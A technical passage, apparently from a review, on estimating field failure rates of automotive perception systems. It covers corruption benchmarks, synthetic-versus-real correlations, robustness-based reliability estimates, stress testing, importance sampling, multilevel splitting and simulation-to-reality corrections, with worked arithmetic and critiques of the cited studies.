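ANT beats AugMix on the full benchmark, averaging about 64 against 66, where lower is better. Its advantage comes entirely from noise, blur and pixelation, which make up 53% of the weight. If they made up less than a third, AugMix would win. This is the same reversal as with the two pedestrian detectors, but with measured results.

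DeepAugment has the best score on the benchmark but does worst on both added corruptions, where even the network with no special training does better. This gap is serious for a car because parked vehicles often hide part of a pedestrian, and a developer couldn't tell from the ImageNet-C scores that the network with the better score handles this less well.

### Whether synthetic disturbances predict real ones

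If engineers knew how often each disturbance occurs in operation at each severity, they could weight the benchmark's error rates by those frequencies. The weighted average would be the failure rate in operation only if the network failed as often on artificial disturbances, such as simulated fog, as on real ones.

Laugros and colleagues tested the weaker requirement that networks which lose little accuracy on synthetic corruptions also lose little on naturally different images. They used 21 image classifiers and five image collections, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. The correlation between robustness to the synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C and robustness to these collections averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.57 for the artistic renditions to 0.86 for photographs collected in the same way as the originals.

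Benchmark scores correlated more strongly with robustness on the natural images when the corruptions were more varied. The researchers sorted 40 candidate corruptions into six groups by how much they overlapped. Across the 21 classifiers, robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.67 with robustness on the natural images. The average rose to 0.72 with one corruption from each of the six groups and to 0.75 with three from each. Even the best of these selections left much of the difference between classifiers unexplained.

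Agnihotri and colleagues made a comparison closer to driving, using segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 synthetic corruptions, and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlations between synthetic and real results ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the accuracy measure and on whether the synthetic result was an average or the worst case.

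The correlations for particular conditions differed much more. The last column of the table below gives √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This is the error left after predicting the real result from the synthetic one, as a fraction of the spread between networks.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.76 | 65% |
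| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 50% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 73% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 94% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 96% |

Synthetic fog was almost useless for predicting which networks would do well in real fog. Synthetic frost, which lays a photograph of ice crystals over the image, worked considerably better. Synthetic snow gave the best predictions, even though it looked unlike real snow. Engineers therefore can't tell from a corruption's name or appearance whether it will predict performance in the real condition.

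The overall correlation of 0.76 may also overstate how useful the synthetic score is. The networks range from U-Net, from 2015, to designs from 2023, and newer networks tend to do better on every kind of test. A developer choosing between two recent networks of similar quality would learn less from the synthetic score than this correlation suggests.

### Ranking networks and predicting a level

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, which is a fair reading of their data apart from the exceptions in the table. However, a correlation is unaffected by scale, so it can't show whether predicted failure rates are accurate. If every detector missed ten times as many people in real fog as in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1, but every predicted miss rate in fog would be ten times too low. Detector A's miss rate in fog would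 be 20% instead of 2%, and its field rate would be 4.3 × 10⁻³ instead of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Engineers who have tested several detectors in both synthetic and real fog can fit a line to the pairs of results and use it to predict a new detector's miss rate in real fog from its result in synthetic fog. But this requires recordings of real fog, and it is usually better to test the new detector on those recordings directly.

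A ranking of conditions is still useful for planning tests. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested five detectors in a simulator in which a car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h. The 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Fog and a low sun had the largest effect among the weather conditions, which is a good reason to give them their own condition classes and test them more heavily.

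The fraction of the 972 scenarios that went badly would not be a failure rate, because a third of all drives in the grid take place after sunset, a third in the densest fog, and three quarters with some obstruction. The criterion also measures confidence rather than counting misses. A scenario went well if the five detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 at least 25.55 m before the sign, roughly the stopping distance on dry asphalt. Vassilev and colleagues used the same distance in the rainy scenarios, although their own formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 m on wet asphalt.

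They also used disagreement between the detectors as a sign of uncertainty, which works only if the detectors make different mistakes. In one scenario with an altered stop sign in clear weather, average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came closer, while disagreement shrank because the detectors were making the same mistake of giving the sign low confidence.

### From disturbed recordings to a moving car

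Even an accurate prediction of errors on recorded images may be a poor guide to how the vehicle behaves. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 digital disturbances to recorded data from a car's camera and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They then added the disturbances that their computer could generate fast enough to the same car's live sensor data while it drove along a public street at 20 km/h. The camera network produced steering commands directly, while the lidar system detected obstacles and planned a path around them.

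For the camera, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure rate on the road was 0.56. For the lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. None of the five most harmful camera disturbances on recordings were among the five most harmful on the road. For the lidar, the two lists had two disturbances in common.

The two tests sometimes gave very different results for lidar. Randomly removing laser points cut detections by 26% on average, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. Impulse noise cut detections by less than 4%, but the car failed at all three severities. An average over images does not capture when errors occur. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared and reappeared during the drives, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

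The study also allows a small comparison between synthetic and real disturbances. With synthetic raindrops at the highest severity, the original camera network completed its route. With real raindrops on the windshield, it failed in all three runs. The route with real raindrops was longer, so the comparison isn't exact, but the synthetic test gave too optimistic a result. Synthetic glare was a better predictor of real failures. The network failed at the three highest severities of synthetic glare and in all three runs in real sunlight.

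Synthetic disturbances worked much better as training material. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera network on disturbed images, it completed all 12 runs on wet ground or with mud, glare or raindrops, while the original completed only one. This is strong evidence that retraining helped, but 12 runs without a failure only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 22% per run, and all 12 took place on the street where the training data came from.

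Some developers use robustness tests to set the maximum permitted disturbance instead of calculating an average score. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, examined such limits for Alpamayo R1, a model from their employer, NVIDIA, that plans a car's path from camera images. They added Gaussian noise at four strengths (10, 30, 50 and 70) to 1,996 recorded driving scenes and looked for the strongest noise that raised the average path error by less than 15%.

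The limit for all scenes together was 50. For individual manoeuvres it ranged from 30, for moving right around an obstacle, to 70, for stop signals, junctions, right turns and overtaking. The limit of 30 is based on only seven scenes. The differences between manoeuvres are uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for all seven include both 50 and 70. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also call the 15% allowance arbitrary.

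Their clearer result concerns severity, and it covers darkened, brightened and foggy scenes as well as noisy ones. The model gives a verbal reason for each plan, and the researchers examined the cases in which any of these disturbances changed that reason. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases led to very large changes in the planned path, compared with 2.9% for keeping in lane, even though stop signals had the looser noise limit. Averaging the path error hides this difference, because many small deviations can produce the same mean as a few dangerous ones. Converting a noise limit into a failure rate would also require knowing how often the camera's noise exceeds it and how often the car fails below it.

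### Turning local robustness into a rate

One line of research does calculate a failure rate from robustness tests. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the weighted sum over condition classes, but shrinks each class to a tiny cell around a single input. Dong and colleagues' definition of a failure rate comes from a longer account of the same method.

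Local robustness is the probability that a network gives the same label to random inputs within a small region. It can't give a failure rate by itself, because a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust even when the label is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure the probability that the network gives the correct label, which they call astuteness.

Doing this for a whole cell requires knowing the correct label everywhere in it. The method relies on an earlier finding that any two images with different labels in the datasets examined were at least 2r apart, where r was three to seven times the size of the disturbances that robustness researchers usually apply. If a cell is smaller than r, all the inputs in it should have the same correct label.

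The failure rate and the variance of its estimate are then

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(\hat\lambda_i^2\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Op}}_i)+\widehat{\mathrm{Op}}_i^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda_i)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda_i)\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Op}}_i)\Bigr)$$

where Op_i is the probability that an input in service falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. The upper bound with 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

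The main example is a challenge set by the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, which replaces images with points in a square with sides of length 1. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could represent red and green signals. The closest points from different classes are 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. They estimate the probability that an input falls in each cell by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill over every data point and adds up the hills. They draw random points from each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.

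The table gives their results for this example, two more sets of points, and two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object).

| Dataset | Error on test data | Unweighted mean over cells | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
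| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | None |

Ordinary robustness scores are not weighted by frequency of use. In the main example, adding this weighting raises the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049. Most errors lie near the boundary between the two classes, where most of the data also lie.

The upper bounds are suspiciously close to the estimates. In the main example, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004, but the printed upper bound of 0.004899 fits the formula only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

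The formula also treats the errors in the cell estimates as independent, although they are correlated because each hill in the density estimate spreads over many cells. In the main example, the hills have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells. If the errors in all 62,500 cells were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times as large, which would raise the printed bound to about 0.0069.

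### Why the estimate is lower than the test error

Even the larger bounds are far below the network's error rate of 0.018 on test data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness, since it makes few errors in the average cell, but this describes the gap without explaining it. The method assumes that the data are random draws from the operational profile. If they are, the error rate on new test data directly estimates λ, which the sum over cells is also meant to estimate. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the cell estimate would imply about 5 errors in a test of 1,000 points, compared with 18 at the measured rate.

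The cause is probably how the method labels cells that contain no data points. Zhao and colleagues have the network classify random points from each empty cell and treat the majority answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method takes the wrong answer as the correct label and estimates an error rate of 0 instead of 1. With two classes, the estimate for an empty cell cannot exceed one half.

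Suppose the true boundary between the classes is a vertical line through the middle of the square, at 0.5, and the network places it at 0.518. If points are equally likely everywhere, the network misclassifies the 1.8% that fall between the two lines. This strip is four and a half cells wide. If its cells are empty, the network outvotes the truth in the four columns that lie entirely inside the strip. Only the column of 250 cells that the network's own boundary cuts in half shows any errors, and the estimate is

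$$250 \times 0.000016 \times 0.5 = 0.002$$

The true error rate is nine times as high. In empty cells, the method therefore measures how much of the operation lies close to the network's boundary, but the errors depend on how far that boundary is from the true one.

The other results fit this explanation. The test error is nearly ten times the estimate for the sparse points but only one and a half times the estimate for the dense ones, where the network had more data to learn the boundary from. In the main example, the network misclassified only 0.05% of its training data, so it is almost always right in cells whose labels come from training points, and most of its errors must be in other cells. If 1.3% of operation fell in empty cells that the network gets entirely wrong, that would account for the whole gap.

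Zhao and colleagues state that the vote relies on the network doing better than random guessing in every cell. They concede that this assumption fails in any region where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label samples there. But a safety assessment most needs to find those regions, and the vote doesn't show where they are. Engineers can at least compare the estimate with the error rate on test data not used for training or for labelling the cells. If the estimate is clearly lower, they should not use it.

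The assumption that the data follow the operational profile is easier to fix. Training sets are often balanced instead, but Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers can estimate the cell probabilities from unlabelled recordings of operation.

### Extending the method to images

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, which is too many dimensions to divide into cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximation from them. They compress MNIST images to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 images to 16, then divide the compressed space into cells. To test a cell, they choose points in it, find the corresponding images, add random noise to the pixels and count the misclassifications.

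Even the compressed space has far too many cells to test them all, since dividing each of 16 numbers into ten intervals gives 10¹⁶ cells. The researchers tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 cells took 6.7 seconds each, or about 43 hours of computing in total.

They recommend testing enough cells to cover a chosen share of operation, such as 99%, and making the worst-case assumption that the network always fails in the rest. The untested 1% would then add 0.01 to the estimate, about 15 times the miss rate of Detector A. A less cautious option is to assume that the network fails in the untested cells at the average rate of the tested ones.

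Dong and colleagues instead pick cells at random from those around the recorded images and weight each result by the cell's estimated probability. This corrects the frequencies only if the recordings are spread evenly over the possible inputs. If the recordings already follow the operational profile, common conditions are double-counted, because they appear more often in the sample and also receive larger weights. In the three-condition example, if each condition took up an equal part of the compressed space, fog's share would shrink from 2% to 0.06%, and Detector A's estimated miss rate would fall from 6.6 to about 1.6 per 10,000 encounters. A plain average over the sampled cells would avoid the double counting.

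For both image collections, the estimated failure rate is higher than the test error, the reverse of the result for points. This is probably because the method treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, so it fills the region around each image with random changes to individual pixels. Real cameras produce some noise, but two photographs of the same pedestrian differ mainly in light, position and posture. The estimate of 0.23 for CIFAR-10 therefore applies to a camera with much more pixel noise than the test photographs contain. Zhao and colleagues accept that the distribution within a cell should reflect natural variation, and list finding that distribution as an unsolved problem.

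The method also has to measure very small error rates within a cell. If the network misclassifies one input in a million, engineers would need about three million random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that the network's answer stays the same throughout a region. But the proven region is usually smaller than the cell, and a cautious engineer has to count the rest of the cell as failures. For the image collections, Zhao and colleagues used multilevel splitting, which estimates the rate of rare errors through a series of more frequent intermediate events.

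## Stress testing and simulating rare failures

Stress testing means deliberately searching for conditions in which a system fails. In a simulator, this search can take hours to find failures that would take years to appear on the road, so developers use it to find faults to repair. It can also help estimate how often failures occur in service, but only if engineers know how much more often each situation arises in the search than in normal operation.

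### Finding failures and estimating their probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, called falsification; finding the most likely failure; and estimating the probability that the system fails, which is the only one of the three that gives a failure rate.

Falsification nearly always finds a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driving system could avoid. Finding that crash shows that it is possible, but not how often it happens.

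Some methods both search for failures and estimate their probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model that takes little compute to run to the results of earlier simulations. They use it to choose the next simulations, find the most likely failure and estimate the overall probability of failure.

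### Test sets enriched with hard cases

Developers can also stress a network by adding difficult images to its test set. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test set as one that contains problematic inputs, so they expect measured performance to fall as the test set improves. They look for a gap in the data, add images that fill it, and check whether the network does worse on them.

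They tried this on a network that recognises stop signs and on one that labels the pixels of railway scenes. The second network's score is mean IoU, which applies the overlap measure used for boxes to pixels and averages it over the classes.

| Test | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs missed, artificial snow | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs missed, images made to trigger unusual activity in the network | 3.33% | 98.33% |
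| Mean IoU on railway scenes, artificial fog | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Mean IoU on railway scenes, random pixel noise | 57.89% | About 5% |

The railway images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labelled conditions (99.7%). The weather labels did not include fog, so this coverage figure did not reflect the weakness that the fog test exposed.

None of the figures for altered images is a field failure rate. If half the stop-sign images had snow, the measured miss rate would be 18%, but the field rate would be 3.9% if snow made up 2% of encounters in service and artificial snow affected the network as real snow does. Engineers can make this correction for snow because they know which images contain it, but not for the images with the 98.33% miss rate, because nobody knows how often anything like them occurs on a road.

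Choosing images by their results also biases the estimated failure rate. Suppose a network misses the sign in 100 of 1,000 snowy images, and the developers keep those 100 and only 100 of the others. The measured miss rate in snow rises from 10% to 50%, and weighting it by how often the system operates in snow does not correct the error. The selected images are still useful for debugging, but the estimate has to come from images that the developers chose without looking at the results.

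### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues developed it for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The method needs a simulator and a disturbance model, which gives the probability of each random influence on the system, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn.

At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance x, the simulator moves forward, and the program receives a reward:

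$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

R_E is a fixed bonus, d measures how far the run was from a failure, and p(x) is the probability of the disturbance. The penalty d guides the program towards near misses and then failures. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the one with the most likely sequence of disturbances scores highest.

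Lee and colleagues choose the disturbances using Monte Carlo tree search. The program tries many sequences, running more simulations of those that begin like earlier successful ones while still testing some it has rarely tried. This requires no knowledge of how the tested system works. The program only sets the seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random draws, so engineers can replay any failure exactly. A variant searches for likely situations in which a new version of a system fails and the old one does not.

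In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied the method to perception. They replayed 20-second lidar recordings of 123 street scenes in clear weather and used a physical model of rain to remove, shift and add laser points. The system under test detected vehicles, tracked them and predicted their paths. It failed if it lost a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 m, or predicted a final position more than 15 m from the true one.

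In a simpler demonstration, each laser point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing. The search removed points at every time step at first, and fewer as it progressed. Eventually, it found that removing 15 points at a single time step rotated the vehicle's detected heading by almost 180°, so the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the wrong way. An attack that ignored probabilities removed 112 points. Under the disturbance model, each additional missing point makes a sequence nine times less likely, so the 15-point failure is much more relevant to real driving.

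However, the search returns only the most likely failure, while the probability of failure has to include every set of lost points that causes one. If a vehicle has 100 laser points, the chance of losing one particular set of 15 and no others is about 10⁻¹⁹, but there are so many such sets that the chance of losing exactly 15 points is about 3%.

The share of scenes with a failure is not a failure rate either. It varied widely for the same system and the same scenes.

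| Search method | Scenes in which it found a failure |
|---|---|
| Attack that ignores probabilities | 69.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing, heavy rain (20–40 mm/h) | 51.2% |
| Adaptive stress testing, lighter rain (5–15 mm/h) | 31.7% |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% |
| Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% |

Even the random search does not give a failure rate, because it made up to 2,000 attempts per scene and counted the scene if any attempt produced a failure. A scene in which one attempt in 7,000 produces a failure has a 25% chance of being counted. Dividing the number of attempts that produced a failure by the total number of attempts would have estimated the failure probability in that kind of rain.

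### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a simulated car crashes if its camera misses a stopped vehicle in six successive images. The camera misses each image with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, so the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. (Real errors cluster, but independence keeps the arithmetic simple.)

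As in direct counting, precision depends on the number of failures. A standard error of 10% of the true value requires about 100 crashes, and therefore about 10⁸ ordinary runs.

Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in normal operation, and I(x) equal 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Engineers can draw the runs from a different distribution q(x), because multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability μ unchanged:

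$$\mu=\sum_x I(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Each failure is weighted by p/q, where p is the run's original probability and q is its probability in the altered simulation. If engineers raise the miss probability from 0.1 to 0.5, a run of six misses becomes 5⁶ = 15,625 times as common, so each crash in such a run counts as 1/15,625 of a crash.

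| Miss probability in the simulation | Runs that crash | Weight of each crash | Estimated probability | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (normal operation) | 0.0001% | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 88 |

The estimated probability is one in a million in every row, while the share of runs that crash ranges from one in a million to more than half. If a developer reported only that 53% of the runs crashed, readers could not work out how often crashes happen in the field. Calculating that probability requires both p and q.

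The ideal sampling distribution q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in normal operation. Every run would then have a weight equal to the failure probability μ, so a single run would be enough to find μ. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing μ, so adaptive methods approach it in stages. They run a batch of simulations, select the most dangerous ones, change q to make similar runs more common, and repeat.

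### Perception error models

A perception error model predicts how often a perception system makes a mistake in a given situation, without processing an image. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, built one for a vehicle detector trained on real street images from the KITTI dataset. They ran the detector on the images, recorded which of 37,498 objects it found, and trained a small network to predict the result from the object's type, position, orientation, and how much of it was hidden.

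In the simulator, the model replaces the detector. At each time step, it gives the probability that the detector would detect the car ahead, and a random draw determines whether the car is detected. This saves the time needed to generate images and avoids using artificial images to test a detector trained on real streets.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested emergency braking behind a car that stops abruptly. Both cars start at 70 km/h, 15 m apart, and a run counts as a crash if the measured distance falls below 2 m. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

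| Sampling method | Runs that crashed | Estimated crash probability | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | – |
| Detection probability fixed at 50% | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 18% |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 76% |

The fixed 50% setting produced the most crashes and by far the worst estimate. It caused misses throughout the run, including at distances where a miss does no harm. If the real detector succeeds 99% of the time, a run with 50 detections and 50 misses has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost all of the crash probability comes from runs with few unnecessary misses, which this sampler hardly ever produces. The adaptive sampler learned to lower the detection probability only when the cars were close enough for a miss to matter.

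The standard errors can also mislead. The fixed setting has the smaller standard error, although its estimate is too low by about 33 orders of magnitude if the adaptive result is roughly right. The standard error is computed only from the runs that occurred, so it does not account for important runs that were never sampled.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not a reliable estimate of a real car's crash probability. Small errors in the model multiply over a series of misses. If a crash takes eight misses in a row, a model that puts the probability of each miss at 1% when it is really 2% underestimates the crash probability by a factor of 256. The model also treats the results for different images as independent, given the other car's position. But a camera blinded by the sun would miss the car in all eight images. If that happened in one braking manoeuvre in a million, the crash probability would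 be about 200 million times the estimate.

Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather and time of day, does not cover false alarms, and must be well calibrated for the result to hold. An error model for safety work would need weather and time of day among its inputs, and enough real images from each condition to measure the miss rate.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. The engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and a series of increasingly dangerous levels, the last of which is the failure. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before:

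$$P(\text{failure})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{level }k\mid\text{level }k-1)$$

In the camera example, the levels can be one miss, two successive misses, and so on up to six. The simulation starts with n runs, and about a tenth of them reach the first level. The program discards the rest, copies the runs that reached the level until it has n again, and continues each copy with new random draws. After six rounds, it multiplies the fractions of runs that reached each level to estimate the probability of six successive misses.

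If all K steps have the same probability s and the results are independent, the squared relative standard error is approximately

$$\frac{K(1-s)}{s\,n}$$

For six levels with s = 0.1 and n runs per level, the squared relative standard error is 54/n. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, which is about 3,000 times fewer than the 10⁸ ordinary runs.

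| Levels | Probability of each step | Total runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary simulation) | 0.000001 | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 32,400 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 31,100 |

Real applications save less, partly because copies of the same run resemble each other and so provide less information than independent runs. The measure of danger must also rise before the failure occurs. If a detector tracks a pedestrian perfectly and then loses them without warning, the method has no intermediate level to use.

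### The openpilot study

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha combined splitting and importance sampling to test openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. By then, drivers had installed it in more than 4,500 vehicles. The researchers connected openpilot to the driving simulator CARLA and fed the software simulated camera images.

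Each run put six cars on a kilometre of motorway for up to ten seconds. It had 426 parameters, which set the weather, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and very near misses. The splitting program set its levels as it went, by discarding the safest runs in each round and replacing them with slightly altered copies of the rest. The researchers then trained a generative model on the dangerous runs and used it as the distribution q for importance sampling.

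Openpilot failed in about one of 10,000 runs. A ten-second run at 20 m/s covers 200 m, so this is about one failure per 2,000 km (1,250 miles). Splitting alone reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with the same number of ordinary runs, but it was worse than ordinary simulation for events more common than one in 1,000. When splitting was combined with the trained model, ordinary simulation needed about a hundred times as many runs to reach the same precision. The check on this result was rough, because the 160,000 ordinary runs used as the reference would contain only about 16 failures.

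The failures fell into four groups, which paired direct sunlight or rain with a small or large difference in speed. In one run, sunlight on the camera kept openpilot from detecting a blue car ahead, and openpilot hit the car from behind. In rain, openpilot misjudged the lane boundaries. The median rain failure was twice as likely as the median sunlight failure.

The planning software also contributed to a sunlight crash that the researchers examined closely. The perception software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software relied on the average estimate, which had shifted forward, and accelerated. Testing the camera network alone would have revealed the perception failure but not the acceleration.

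The simulation left out driver monitoring and the radar that most cars with openpilot had, so the estimate does not describe those cars in normal use. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed weather. According to the formulas in the study's appendix, it rains in 42% of runs, always at an intensity of at least 70 out of 100. The sun is equally likely to be at any height from 0° to 90°, so there are no night runs, and it is within 10° of the horizon in 11% of runs. In Berlin, the sun never rises above 62°, and at the equinox it is within 10° of the horizon for about 18% of daylight hours.

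Norden and colleagues concede that an inaccurate distribution biases the result. With better exposure data, engineers can correct part of this bias by replacing p in the weights p/q, without running new simulations. If two thirds of the failures occurred in rain and it really rains 10% of the time, the corrected rate would be one failure in about 1,850 miles. New weights cannot correct for night driving, because the simulation never included it.

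### Simulated and real images

Even with the right mix of conditions, the tested software may react differently to simulated images than to real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem. A simulator that is too easy gives false confidence, and one with unrealistic defects produces failures that never happen on the road. Only 61 of the studies reported measurements in more than one of four categories (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes). A study that measures only how realistic the images are cannot show whether the car crashes as often in simulation as on the road.

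Realistic appearance is a poor test of whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real street images with synthetic versions of the same scenes made by ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would shift a network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels show which parts of the scene the output depends on.

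For all three networks tested, the similarity of a real image and its synthetic version, or of the network's outputs on them, was at most weakly related to whether the network relied on the same parts of the scene in both. A network might give the right steering angle for both images but use the lane markings in the real one and an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. Adding simulated fog would then test its use of the artefact rather than of the lane markings. Comparing the parts of the scene the network relies on can reveal such a mismatch, but it does not show how far the failure rate estimated in simulation is from the real one.

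A more direct check is to compare how the perception system performs in real and simulated conditions. The framework in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) compares the system's response in artificial rain with its response in real rain of equivalent intensity, and widens the stated uncertainty when the two differ.

### Correcting simulation with paired real data

If engineers have real drives and simulations of the same drives, they can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use n real drives with matching simulations and k further simulations:

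$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

F is the result of a real drive, G the result of its simulation, and G′ the result of an additional simulation. The second sum is the simulator's average over many scenes, and the first corrects it with the real results. The factor β sets how much the estimate relies on the simulator. With the best β, the variance is

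$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The simulator may be wrong on average, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones.

Luo and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, estimated a car's average closest distance to other vehicles at junctions. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and 138 real drives with 781 additional simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and adding simulations hardly changed the variance of the estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to get valid confidence intervals from a few paired real and simulated trials.

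These methods answer the objection about realism for averages and frequent events, but much less well for rare failures. Suppose one drive in 10,000 fails, and 80% of the failures on the road also occur in the matching simulation, and vice versa. The correlation is then about 0.8. Even with unlimited simulations, estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take 360,000 real drives, compared with a million without the simulator. A set of 138 real drives would almost certainly contain no failure from which to learn the correction. Luo and colleagues state that their method estimates averages and assumes the drives are a fair sample of operation.

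Near misses are common enough to compare between road tests and simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, rates of 3.4% and 2.25%. The 95% confidence interval for the road rate minus the simulated rate runs from about −0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, so the simulator could be accurate or could be missing more than half of the near misses. The developers then improve the simulator until it produces 58 near misses. They would need new road data to check the improved version fairly, and agreement on near misses would still not prove agreement on crashes.

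Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, point out that both importance sampling and these corrections work best when the simulator is close to reality. They propose using many deliberately varied simulators to predict the next real trial, and giving more weight to trials for which the prediction is strong. This method still requires real trials, and it is more accurate than a plain average only if the weights reduce variance by more than the squared bias they introduce.

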